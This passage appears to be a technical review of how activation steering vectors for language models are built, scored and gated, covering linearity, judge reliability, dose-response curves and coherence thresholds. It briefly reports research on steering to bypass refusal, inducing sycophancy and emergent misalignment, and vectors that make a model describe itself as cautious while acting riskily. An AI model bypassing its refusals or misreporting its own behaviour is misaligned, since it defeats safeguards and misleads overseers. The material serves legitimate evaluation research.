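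Gao and colleagues keep the assumption that concepts are directions but drop the assumption that those directions are at right angles to each other. For any text, they consider the straight line from its current activation to one that would express the concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many texts will point partly off that line, and this off-line part may help the concept appear or hold it back, depending on which other concepts are present in the text. They show that a researcher can calculate how large this part is, but not which effect it will have. If they are right, the same well-built vector will work on some prompts and fail on others, and better averaging will not fully fix this.

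### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt, of Columbia University, tested the two claims directly in November 2026. He used gradient descent to train steering vectors for several tasks, including making the model's responses negative in sentiment. The training also penalised departures from the model's usual predictions.

His first experiment produced a single vector that, at each of four coefficients, steered for a different one of four tasks and not for the other three. If scaling a vector only changed the intensity of a trait, the four coefficients should have given four amounts of one trait. In his second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered well for a different task. Their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

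Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so their existence doesn't show that an ordinary flattery vector would produce something other than flattery at twice the strength. He answers that averages of activations are odd objects too, that trained vectors steer better than mean differences, and that anyone who considers mean differences more natural should define "natural". This is a reasonable argument against the claim that every direction behaves linearly. It leaves open how often the vectors that researchers actually use change their effect as the strength increases, which matters most to someone testing one.

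He also grants that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear, at least in some contexts. But he objects to relying on linearity as a general rule, and recommends strong evaluations instead. This means testing a vector at the strength at which it will be used, and testing two vectors together if a system will combine them.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested the hypothesis differently, using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many separate features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. If a steering vector for a concept encodes that concept, the matching feature should be prominent in the autoencoder's breakdown of the vector. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was no better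 than chance. The test depends on the autoencoder having found the right features and on their labels being accurate, so the vectors may not be the only reason for this result.

### Whether steering recreates a natural state

A vector might work by putting the model into the internal state that a good prompt would have produced. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with function vectors, which represent tasks such as translating English into Spanish. To build one, they gave a model prompts with ten worked examples of the task each, identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task, and averaged those heads' outputs at the last token over 45 such prompts.

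The test used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they demonstrated the task. The correct prompt contained examples such as dog → perro and cat → gato, while the shuffled prompt reassigned the answers, so that dog led to gato. Each intervention was applied to the shuffled prompt and scored by how far it moved the model towards the right answer. The reference intervention copied the activation from the correct prompt into the last token at the chosen layer and at every later layer. It made the model choose the right answer on all 64 test prompts, and its effect was set at 1.

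| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer and all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The activation that a correct prompt produces at that layer had almost no effect by itself, so successful steering can't have worked by recreating it. The function vector was also much longer than the difference between the activations for the shuffled and correct prompts. In Qwen, that difference had a median length of 2.74, while the function vector had length 211, which is 77 times as long. In Llama, the function vector was 26 times as long.

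The direction still mattered, but more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, four other vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, far below the function vector's. In Qwen, three of the four did slightly better than the function vector, at 0.612 to 0.665, while the random vector did much worse, at 0.175. For Qwen, adding a large vector in any of several meaningful directions seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

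Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. When they subtracted it at a layer soon after the first, the task-specific effect disappeared, so the model had not quickly converted the vector into a state that persisted without it.

These results cover one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and the vector was added only at the last prompt token. The natural state may be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case adding the vector at a single token and layer could not reproduce it. Function vectors come from attention head outputs, so CAA vectors might behave differently.

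The same researchers found a case where addition did write a state that the model then used. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to track a position through a sequence of moves and write down the state after each move. At one written state, they added the difference between two average activations, restricted to 16 directions, which changed the internal value but not the visible text. The model then applied the next move to the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed with it, so the edit had supplied a state and not just an answer.

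This result largely matches what the linear representation hypothesis predicts, and it uses a difference of averages, as ordinary steering does. A function vector on the first version of the task gave the intended next state 64% of the time, but the change it made was more than twice as large, and only 6% to 13% of that change's energy (its squared length) lay within the 16 directions that held the state.

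### Many vectors for one effect

Even where steering works, the vector need not be the only one that would. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that, for small pushes, infinitely many vectors can have the same effect. The proof replaces the later layers with a linear approximation:

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

Here o₀ is the list of token scores without steering, and o is the list with it. J is a table of how much each token's score changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. Suppose Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v + v₀ gives the same scores as adding v. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v.

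In the toy example, if no token's score depended on the second entry, then adding (3, 0, 2) or (3, 5, 2) would have the same effect on the outputs. A researcher who saw only the outputs could not tell which vector was the model's direction for flattery.

The algebra is sound, but because J changes from prompt to prompt, it needs a v₀ that the later layers ignore on every prompt. The researchers found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions, and took the rest to be inert. Later layers could still respond to a push along a direction in which activations vary little, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the link between low variation and inertness.

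Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. They built vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B, then added to each vector a random direction of length 1 at right angles to it. Trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. But a direction of length 1 may be much shorter than the steering vector. When they used a direction as long as the steering vector, the token scores moved 54% to 105% as much as they had under steering. The original and altered vectors may therefore be hard to tell apart by their trait scores, but they are not equivalent inside the model.

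Other evidence that different vectors can do the same job doesn't depend on the approximation. It includes Braun's comparison of prompt formats and a study of refusal by Cheng and colleagues, who built refusal vectors by three methods. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Cheng and colleagues then traced which connections between later components carried each vector's effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the sets for the three vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also worked for the others, whereas a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. For refusal, at least, vectors that point in quite different directions can act through mostly the same parts of the model.

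## Scoring how strongly the trait appears

Vectors that point in different directions can produce much the same behaviour, so a tester has to judge a vector by what the model does with it. That means turning behaviour into a number, getting the number with and without the vector, and subtracting. If s(α) is the average trait score over a set of test prompts at steering coefficient α, the size of the induced trait is

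Δ(α) = s(α) − s(0)

The same scorer has to produce both numbers, or the difference will include more than the vector's effect.

Subtracting the baseline matters because models show many traits without steering. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, measured sycophancy with philosophical questions that state the user's opinion and offer two answers, one of which agrees with the user. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B preferred the agreeing answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B 84%. A vector that brought both models to 90% would have a Δ of about 30 points on Gemma and only 6 on Qwen. Because of this ceiling problem, a small Δ on a model that already shows the trait can mean either that the vector is weak or that there was little left to induce.

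A tester can avoid the ceiling by choosing prompts on which the model rarely shows the trait, by subtracting the vector and checking that the trait falls, or by testing a second model with a lower baseline. Kelkar and colleagues expected vectors for agreeable roles, such as Peacekeeper, to increase sycophancy. They found no reliable increase on Qwen, where the ceiling could have hidden one. But vectors for the same roles barely raised sycophancy on Gemma, whose baseline was low enough for an increase to show, so the vectors were probably weak on that model.

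Researchers get the score s in four main ways: from answer probabilities, a judge model, the activations, or the model's actions. These methods can give conflicting results for the same vector.

### The probability of the matching answer

The cheapest score comes from two-option questions like those used to build CAA vectors. The model writes nothing. The tester reads the logits z⁺ and z⁻ that the model gives to the letters of the matching and opposed answers and converts them into a probability, as Raj does:

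π = e^(z⁺) / (e^(z⁺) + e^(z⁻))

With logits of 2 and 1, π is 73%. If steering raises the first logit to 3, π becomes 88%. Δ is the average change in π over all the questions.

Kelkar and colleagues instead use the difference between the two log-probabilities, which has no upper limit and rises by 1 in this example. A rise of 1 adds 23 percentage points to a baseline of 50%, but only 9 to Qwen's baseline of 84%. The log scale therefore still shows an effect that the percentage scale would compress near its 100% ceiling.

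Both versions depend on the model having no bias toward a particular answer letter, but many models have one. Gemma chose option A 93% of the time, so Kelkar and colleagues asked each of their 300 questions twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

A multiple-choice score can also make a broken model look successfully steered. At a coefficient of 500, a vector for the role of Pacifist made Qwen repeat "the truth that is the truth" in a loop. A model in this state has no real preference between the two answer letters, so its score drifts towards 50%. Someone trying to reduce sycophancy from 84% would record a 34-point improvement. Kelkar and colleagues treat both a rate near 50% and a log-probability score close to that of random vectors as warning signs.

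A higher probability for the right letter doesn't show that the vector changed how the model evaluates the question, even in a model that works normally. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested this with situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors from questions where A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and relabelled the options in the test questions so that, for example, A meant expected and C meant normal. With those labels, a vector that encoded "expected" should have favoured A.

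The vectors mostly kept pushing towards the old letters. With the original labels, the average push towards the intended answer was 4.63 in log-probability units. Under the five other labellings, the push towards the old letter stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the push towards the intended meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. This is an extreme case of the letter confound in CAA, because each meaning had the same letter in every example. The result varied between datasets, and on a set of moral judgments about actions, the vectors followed the meaning.

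Multiple-choice scores can also disagree with the model's free-text answers. Gao, Peng and colleagues reran the published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 models and had three judge models score the answers. The refusal vector greatly increased the probability of the refusing option but did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but raised judged sycophancy by 1.11 points. Panickssery and colleagues also saw the multiple-choice score fall when they added their sycophancy vector to the larger Llama 2. That drop may reflect a fault in the measure, not only in the vector.

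Raj found a similar mismatch in four newer and older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He chose the layers and coefficients using multiple-choice questions, then collected answers to 24 open-ended prompts for each behaviour. A judge that didn't know which answers came from steered models scored them from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
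| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only trait that increased when Raj added its vector and decreased when he subtracted it. Hallucination increased in both cases, as it would if any disturbance made the answers less accurate. He also had to drop 12 of the 288 sets of three answers because at least one answer in each never ended, a problem that multiple-choice questions can't reveal.

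### A judge's score of free text

To score free text, researchers usually give a judge model the question, the answer and a description of the trait, and ask for a number from 0 to 100. They ask for a coherence score separately. The coherence prompt in *Persona Vectors in Games* by Sun and Zhang (2026) defines 0 as text that isn't valid English, 50 as confused rambling, and 100 as an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. It tells the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct, since a false or cruel answer can still be coherent.

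Researchers often compute the score by averaging the numbers the judge could write, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Suppose a judge gives 50% to the number 80, 30% to 90 and 10% to 70, with the remaining 10% on tokens that aren't numbers. The score is (40 + 27 + 7) / 0.9, or about 82. This average picks up small changes that a single round number would miss.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) computes a weighted score from the judge's 20 most likely tokens. Bas and Novak (2025) also use the top 20 in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, now titled *What Can We Actually Steer?* They treat a score as missing if the judge refuses or if number tokens have less than a quarter of the probability. That rule is sensible, but it could bias a test of a harmful trait, because the judge may refuse to score the worst answers and leave only the milder ones in the average.

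Judges may also give higher scores to answers where the trait is easy to spot. Bas and Novak warn that this could inflate the scores of exaggerated answers compared with subtle, realistic ones.

### Checking the judge

The most direct check on a model judge is to have people rate some of the same answers. In *PERSONA* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's scores for 200 responses had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a second judge from a different company, was about as reliable. Agreement was lower in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), which compared scores for 120 responses. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an average correlation of 0.79 with those of two human raters, whose scores had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, so the judge was useful but noisier than a second person.

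Agreement between the judge and human raters depends on how hard the comparisons are. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), people compared pairs of answers in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs shows that the judge can tell a strong example from a weak one, but not that it can tell a 50 from a 60, a difference that may decide whether a vector passes. *Steering at the Source* used better-controlled comparisons. It checked the trait scores on pairs in which both answers were highly coherent, and the coherence scores on pairs in which both showed the trait strongly. The raters therefore couldn't get the trait right just by preferring the more coherent answer.

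A judge that scores everything 10 points too high can still correlate highly with human scores. That error does little harm here because it cancels when we subtract the baseline. An error that grows with steering strength doesn't cancel, so the human check should include answers from several strengths, as the sample of 120 did.

The judge can also be the model under test. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* used gpt-oss-20b to score both models in its study, one of which was gpt-oss-20b itself. As a check, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini both scored the same steered answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three traits, and their scores produced similar curves. This supports using gpt-oss-20b to judge other models' text, but the check did not test self-grading, and the researchers acknowledge that only an independent judge could rule out bias in self-grading.

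Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs had passed tests that a computer had shown they failed. They then divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. The ratio was between 0.8 and 2.2 for ten of the twelve judges, but about 20 for GPT-5. On a benchmark of medical conversations, self-preference bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. In a separate test of instruction-following, a majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

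In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written the answer removed only about 8% of this bias.

These two studies are about the quality of answers, and the bias might work differently for traits. A model that favours its own text might score it too low for "evil" and too high for empathy. Some of the bias should cancel in Δ because the same model wrote both the steered and the baseline answers, but less will cancel if steering makes the text less like the model's usual writing. Using an unrelated model as the judge avoids this uncertainty.

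### The projection onto the vector

Researchers can also score the trait from the model's activations, without reading the text. The projection measures how far an activation a extends along the steering vector v. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For a = (1, 2, 1) and the toy vector v = (3, 0, 2), the projection is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. The activation is usually an average over all the tokens of an answer.

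Projections onto a trait vector can be informative for an unsteered model. Sun and Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. The altruistic prompts led to higher judge ratings and larger projections on their altruism vector, while the self-interested prompts gave roughly the same projections as no prompt. The model may be self-interested by default, or the vector may represent altruism but not its opposite.

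After steering with v, however, the projection onto v is circular. If we add αv to the activation, the projection becomes

(a + αv) · v = a · v + α|v|²

where |v| is the length of v. In the toy example |v|² is 13, so steering with α = 2 raises the projection from 5 to 31. The extra 26 comes from the arithmetic alone, and it would be the same if the model's words didn't change at all. A random vector would raise its own projection in the same way. Reading the activation a few layers later doesn't solve this, because αv normally persists in the residual stream.

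To avoid the circularity, we can run the finished steered text through the model again without adding the vector, and project the new activations onto v. The score then depends only on the text, but any confound in the vector still affects it. If v partly represents answer length, for example, longer answers will appear to show more of the trait.

### Actions in games

In a game with money at stake, the tester can measure the model's behavior numerically. Sun and Zhang had the steered Qwen model play six games from experimental economics. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering, and up to $55 with the altruism vector at a coefficient of 3.

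In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay a player it previously caused to lose $100. Between steering coefficients of 0 and 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%. Relying on the ratings alone would therefore overstate how much the vector increased the model's generosity.

As steering with a forgiveness vector increased, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. The test was a version of the Trust Game in which the model decides how much money to send to a player who previously kept everything. The amount triples on the way, and the other player chooses how much to return. At high coefficients, the model wrote about rebuilding confidence and recommended sending a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player and focus on what it might gain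 by investing.

Actions need interpretation too. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject an offer and leave both with nothing, so even a selfish player has a reason to make a fair offer. Steering strongly against altruism increased offers in this game and in the Dictator Game, which could be an effect of the vector or a sign that the model was breaking down. At extreme strengths, the model's reasoning sometimes didn't match its final choice. Another model still has to extract the decision from the text. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini for this, for rating the answers, and for filtering the examples used to build the vectors, and they acknowledge that this may be circular.

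### Self-report and behaviour under the same push

Asking a model about itself is easier than observing its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's self-reports match its behavior when the same vector is applied at the same strength in both cases. They used four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and built vectors for risk-taking in nine ways.

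They measured behaviour with two tasks from psychology. In one, the player earns points by turning over cards until they stop or hit a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon, earning more with each pump but risking a burst. They measured self-report with a general personality questionnaire, scored for a profile linked to risk-taking, and a questionnaire that asks directly about risky activities. They read every answer from token probabilities.

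For each vector, they calculated the difference between adding and subtracting it, then divided by the spread of the same difference for random vectors. They counted an effect as clear if it was more than 3.5 of these units beyond the average for random vectors. The medians were:

| What the vectors came from | Ways of building | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
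| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five personality profiles | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people, as in the persona-vector recipe, changed what the models reported about themselves but not what they did. These vectors had a clear effect on self-report in 31 of 40 cases and on behaviour in none, where a case is one combination of method, model and task or questionnaire. Vectors built from the model's own choices had a clear effect on behaviour in all 16 cases. Raising the steering strength did not close the gap.

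The vectors built from task instructions appeared to change both, but partly through surface cues in the instructions. One instruction was to flip as many cards as possible, so its vector may have encoded "choose a large number" as well as "take risks". When the researchers removed twelve such cues from these vectors, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

The directions that changed behaviour were also largely separate from those that changed self-report. The behaviour vectors kept 92% to 97% of their effect after everything they shared with the self-report vectors was removed. When the researchers combined a behaviour vector with a self-report vector pointing the opposite way, the model's reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

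This is strong evidence against using a questionnaire to test whether a vector changes behaviour, but weaker evidence about where a model represents risk-taking. The vectors derived from the model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect on the other task, so they may represent how to play one game instead of a general willingness to take risks. The study covered one trait and single decisions, and longer tasks might give a different result.

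### Dose-response curves

Whichever score a researcher uses, testing one steering strength gives only one data point. A dose-response curve plots the score over a range of coefficients, with a coefficient of zero as the baseline, and a second curve usually shows coherence at the same coefficients.

Bas and Novak measured such curves in November 2025 for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, harmful behaviours, writing styles and imitations of public figures. They steered at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 score each answer for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. The trait score generally rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the start and approached zero at large coefficients, so answers were already less coherent and relevant at the coefficient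 where the trait score peaked.

On average, steered answers were much less coherent and relevant than answers from a model prompted for the behaviour, scoring 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance against about 88 and 80. Compared with prompting the same model, steering produced a slightly higher trait score for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and harmful behaviours (71.3 against 69.4), but a much lower one for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie. Another possible explanation is that they steered every behaviour at the same layer.

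Trait scores don't always follow an inverted U as steering gets stronger. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes three shapes for five traits of an AI agent. Autonomy and deference rose smoothly until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths, then settled into a different, stable behaviour at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, stronger steering only suppressed the model's usual tendency to ask the user, and no strength produced the intended behaviour. Neither the vector's length nor the accuracy of the probe it came from predicted which shape would appear.

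A curve measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, July 2026) compared ordinary chat with an agent setting in which the model uses tools over several turns. Pinto steered models to induce or bypass refusal and located the midpoint of each curve, the dose that gives half the full effect. The midpoint for Llama 3.1 8B was higher in the agent setting than in chat (5.9 against 4.8), while the midpoint for inducing refusal in Qwen2.5-7B was much lower (20.6 against 33.0).

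For Llama, the effect in the agent setting ranged from 7% to 111% of the effect in chat, depending on the dose. In all five cases where Pinto could make the comparison, the vector looked weaker in the agent setting at some doses and stronger at others, so testing at one dose would have hidden this variation.

The sharpest example is OLMo-2-7B, where the effect in the agent setting was 0.995 at dose 30, close to its maximum of 1, and −0.005 at dose 43. The score fell because the text broke down, not because the vector's effect on the trait gradually weakened. Only 23% of outputs were coherent at dose 30, and 1% at dose 43. Pinto's curve fits leave out incoherent runs, so even the score at dose 30 applies to only a minority of the outputs.

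The collapse also made the curve fit unreliable. The fitted midpoint suggested that the agent needed a dose about 20 higher than in chat, but the point where the measured effect first crossed the halfway level suggested a dose about 4 lower. Pinto excluded this case from the study's main conclusions and recommends measuring the whole curve in the setting where the vector will be used.

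## Deciding whether a vector passes the gate

A dose-response curve gives a trait score and a coherence score at every strength, but anyone who wants to use the vector must decide whether it passes. Published rules for deciding this differ mostly in how degraded they allow the text to become and in whether they include a second test of the chosen strength on new prompts.

### The procedure

A complete gate has five steps:

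1. Fix the prompts, the judge and the thresholds. Set aside one group of prompts for choosing the coefficient and another for the final test, and keep the questions that built the vector out of both.
2. Sweep the coefficient. Generate answers with no vector, with the steering vector at several strengths, and with a matched random control, which is a random vector of the same length.
3. Score every answer for the trait and for coherence, using the same judge throughout.
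4. Apply the rule. Among the strengths that meet the coherence threshold, take the one with the largest trait gain. If its gain is too small, or if no strength is coherent enough, the vector fails.
5. Confirm the result. Run the chosen strength on the unseen prompts without changing anything, and apply the rule again.

None of the published rules compared below includes all five steps.

The sweep matters because a vector may work only within a range of strengths. *Leverage Is Not Reach* measures such ranges for pushes along the direction that a single neuron writes into the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model multiply when it should add, so it answers "3+4=" with 12. The switch begins when the push is about 0.3 times as long as a typical activation, and the text begins to break down at about 1.1 times. A tester who tried only 0.1 or only 2 would conclude the neuron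 does nothing useful. If the text breaks down before the behaviour appears, no strength can pass.

The right range also varies between models, even after we allow for the length of their activations. For randomly chosen neurons in seven models, the text collapsed when the push was 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the activation. In Gemma 3 4B, it collapsed when the push was 0.31 times as long as the activation.

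A score of zero can also come from a faulty measurement. In another run in the same study, a neuron seemed to have no effect on arithmetic, but the scorer had parsed only one of the twelve unsteered answers. Letting the model write longer answers fixed the problem. Checking that the scorer works on the baseline takes little effort and prevents this kind of false failure.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester tests a flattery vector at three strengths, with 40 prompts per condition. The rule requires an average coherence score of at least 75 and a trait score at least 30 points above that of a random vector.

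| α | Trait score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 94 |
| 1 | 38 | 90 |
| 2 | 71 | 81 |
| 3 | 44 | 46 |

At α = 2, the random vector scores 15 for the trait. The steering vector therefore gains 71 − 15 = 56 points over it. To see how much of this could be chance, suppose that scores within each condition have a standard deviation of 30. The 95% margin on the difference between two averages of 40 answers is

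1.96 × 30 × √(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 13

The true gain is therefore probably between 43 and 69 points. The whole range is above 30, and coherence, at 81, is above its floor, so the vector passes at α = 2.

A fixed test at α = 3 would have failed the same vector because its coherence score there is 46, far below the floor. The trait score also drops to 44, so if the random vector still scored 15, the gain would be 29, just under the threshold. The tester would report a bad vector when the problem was that α was too high. A fixed test at α = 1 would also have failed it, with a gain of about 23.

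The coherence result is less certain than the trait result. If coherence scores also have a standard deviation of 30, the margin of error on a single average of 40 answers is about 9 points, so the true average at α = 2 could be as low as 72. The vector would fail a stricter rule that required the lower end of the interval to be above the floor. The trait score of 71 is probably slightly too high, because the tester chose α = 2 for having the best score.

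Both problems are reasons to run α = 2 again on 40 new prompts. Suppose the vector now scores 66, the random vector scores 17, and coherence is 79. The gain is 49, and the vector passes again. If coherence had been 73, the vector would have failed, and the tester should report that result. Then trying α = 1.8 would turn the new prompts into another tuning set.

### Why broken text must not count

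The gate needs a separate coherence condition because trait scorers often give incoherent text the wrong score. *Leverage Is Not Reach* describes a neuron in Qwen3-4B that switches the model's answers from English to Chinese. Steering this neuron close to the point of collapse makes the model repeat Chinese characters without meaning, which a detector that only checks for Chinese characters counts as a success.

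Judge models can also count incoherent text as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful in general. A judge scores each answer for alignment and coherence. When asked whether a text endorses harm, the judge doesn't rate word salad as harmless, so the measured rate of misalignment rises whenever the model's answers become less fluent. The study therefore counts an answer as misaligned only if its coherence score is at least 50.

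How the tester counts broken answers also matters. In another invented case, 32 of 40 steered answers are broken, and the judge finds the trait in 20 of those and in 6 of the 8 readable ones.

| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The trait in any answer | 26 / 40 | 65% |
| The trait in readable answers, out of the readable ones | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| The trait in readable answers, out of all answers | 6 / 40 | 15% |

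A gate should use the last figure, because the 75% covers only the eight readable answers and a user would get broken text four times out of five. Pinto's near-perfect score for OLMo-2-7B at dose 30 has the same weakness.

The 15% rate is also ambiguous on its own. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which counts only answers with a coherence score above 50, warns that a low rate of misaligned answers doesn't establish safe behaviour, because incoherent answers aren't counted as misaligned. A weak vector and one that destroys coherence can both score 15%. Reporting the share of readable answers, here 20%, alongside the rate distinguishes these cases.

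#### Detecting collapse without a judge

A program can catch some broken text by itself. *Leverage Is Not Reach* uses the distinct-bigram ratio, which is the number of different adjacent word pairs divided by the total number of pairs. A text that repeats the same five words has only five different pairs however long it runs, so 100 words of it score 5/99, or about 0.05, which is below the cut-off of 0.30.

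Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a program that splits on spaces gives it a perfect ratio of 1.0, even when it is pure repetition. For such scripts, the study uses the share of distinct characters instead. It also rejects two simpler checks, answer length and entropy. Answer length penalises short correct answers and can reward long loops. Entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, fails because it is low for repetition and high for scrambled text, with normal writing in between.

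Fluent but off-topic text is harder to catch. At large doses, some of the Qwen models in the study drifted into boilerplate or templates unrelated to the question. The word pairs were varied, so these answers passed the ratio test. Catching them requires a judge that sees the question as well as the answer. *ORBIT* (2026), which steers several attributes at once, defines coherence for its judge as good grammar, internal consistency and responsiveness to the question.

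The gate can also be too strict. A long answer may show the trait clearly and then become incoherent near the end, and a coherence check on the whole answer would discard it. *Leverage Is Not Reach* recommends scoring such answers at several cut-off points and reporting the coherence of the ending separately.

#### Averages and single answers

A minimum average coherence score allows more broken text than it seems to, because judges give most readable answers the top mark. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), 872 of 960 coherence scores were exactly 100, and the lowest was 15. With scores like these, an average of 75 could come from 30 answers that scored 100 and 10 that scored 0, and it rarely means that every answer is slightly confused. A vector that produced gibberish a quarter of the time would still meet a minimum of 75.

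A floor on each answer avoids this, but it makes noise in the judge matter more. The same study contained 195 pairs of identical questions and answers. The judge ran at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness, and gave matching scores in 193 pairs. In the other two, the scores differed by 10 and 20 points. A 20-point error on one answer shifts an average over 40 answers by only half a point, but under a per-answer floor it can decide whether that answer counts. Errors this rare should seldom change the result of a gate unless the vector is already close to the threshold.

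Different judges agree fairly well about coherence. *ORBIT* used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, then rescored one full set of results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from a different company. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.86 for coherence and 0.78 for the traits. Changing the judge did not alter the ranking of steering methods when two or three attributes were steered at once, but the top two methods swapped places when only one was steered.

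### Floors, targets and combined scores

The simplest published rule is to use the steering setting with the highest trait score among those that meet a coherence floor. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown applied it in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026) to 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, sarcasm and all-caps emphasis, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each preference, they tried coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers and kept the combination with the highest average trait score and an average coherence of at least 75. They then searched within 0.5 of that coefficient in steps of 0.1, using the same rule, and stopped early if the trait score reached 90. They note that earlier work usually set the floor at 50, and chose 75 because they wanted outputs unlikely to contain repetition.

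The researchers scored each combination on only five questions, so the choice is noisy. With a standard deviation of 30, as in the invented example, the margin of error on an average of five answers is about 26 points. If all ten combinations in the coarse search were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The five questions also came from the same set that the researchers used to build the vectors. Subbiah and colleagues describe their scores on this kind of question as a best case. Even so, some vectors produced incoherent text, more often in Qwen, or little of the trait, more often in Llama.

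*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* used a looser gate. It fixed α at 2, tried many layers, and chose the layer with the highest trait score among those with a coherence of at least 50. The researchers report that steering for single traits at this strength made the models' answers incoherent, which suggests that a floor of 50 was too low for their purposes.

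When they combined eight traits, they instead measured the gain in trait score and the loss of coherence for 43 settings, and looked for the settings that no other setting beat on both. From these they picked one that favoured the trait and another that favoured coherence. This kind of trade-off curve shows how much coherence is lost for each extra point of trait score. It doesn't give a pass or a fail, because some setting is always on the curve, however bad the vector is.

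#### A fixed target for coherence

A floor makes it hard to compare two vectors, since one may reach its best trait score at a coherence of 76 and the other at 95. *Steer Like the LLM*, from May 2026, instead compares trait scores at the same coherence. For each vector, it uses binary search to find the strength at which average coherence is 80. The search starts with a range of 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint, α = 5. If average coherence is above 80, the strength can go up, so the search keeps the upper half of the range. Otherwise it keeps the lower half. Ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.01. The researchers then estimate the trait score at a coherence of exactly 80 by drawing a straight line between the nearest results above and below it.

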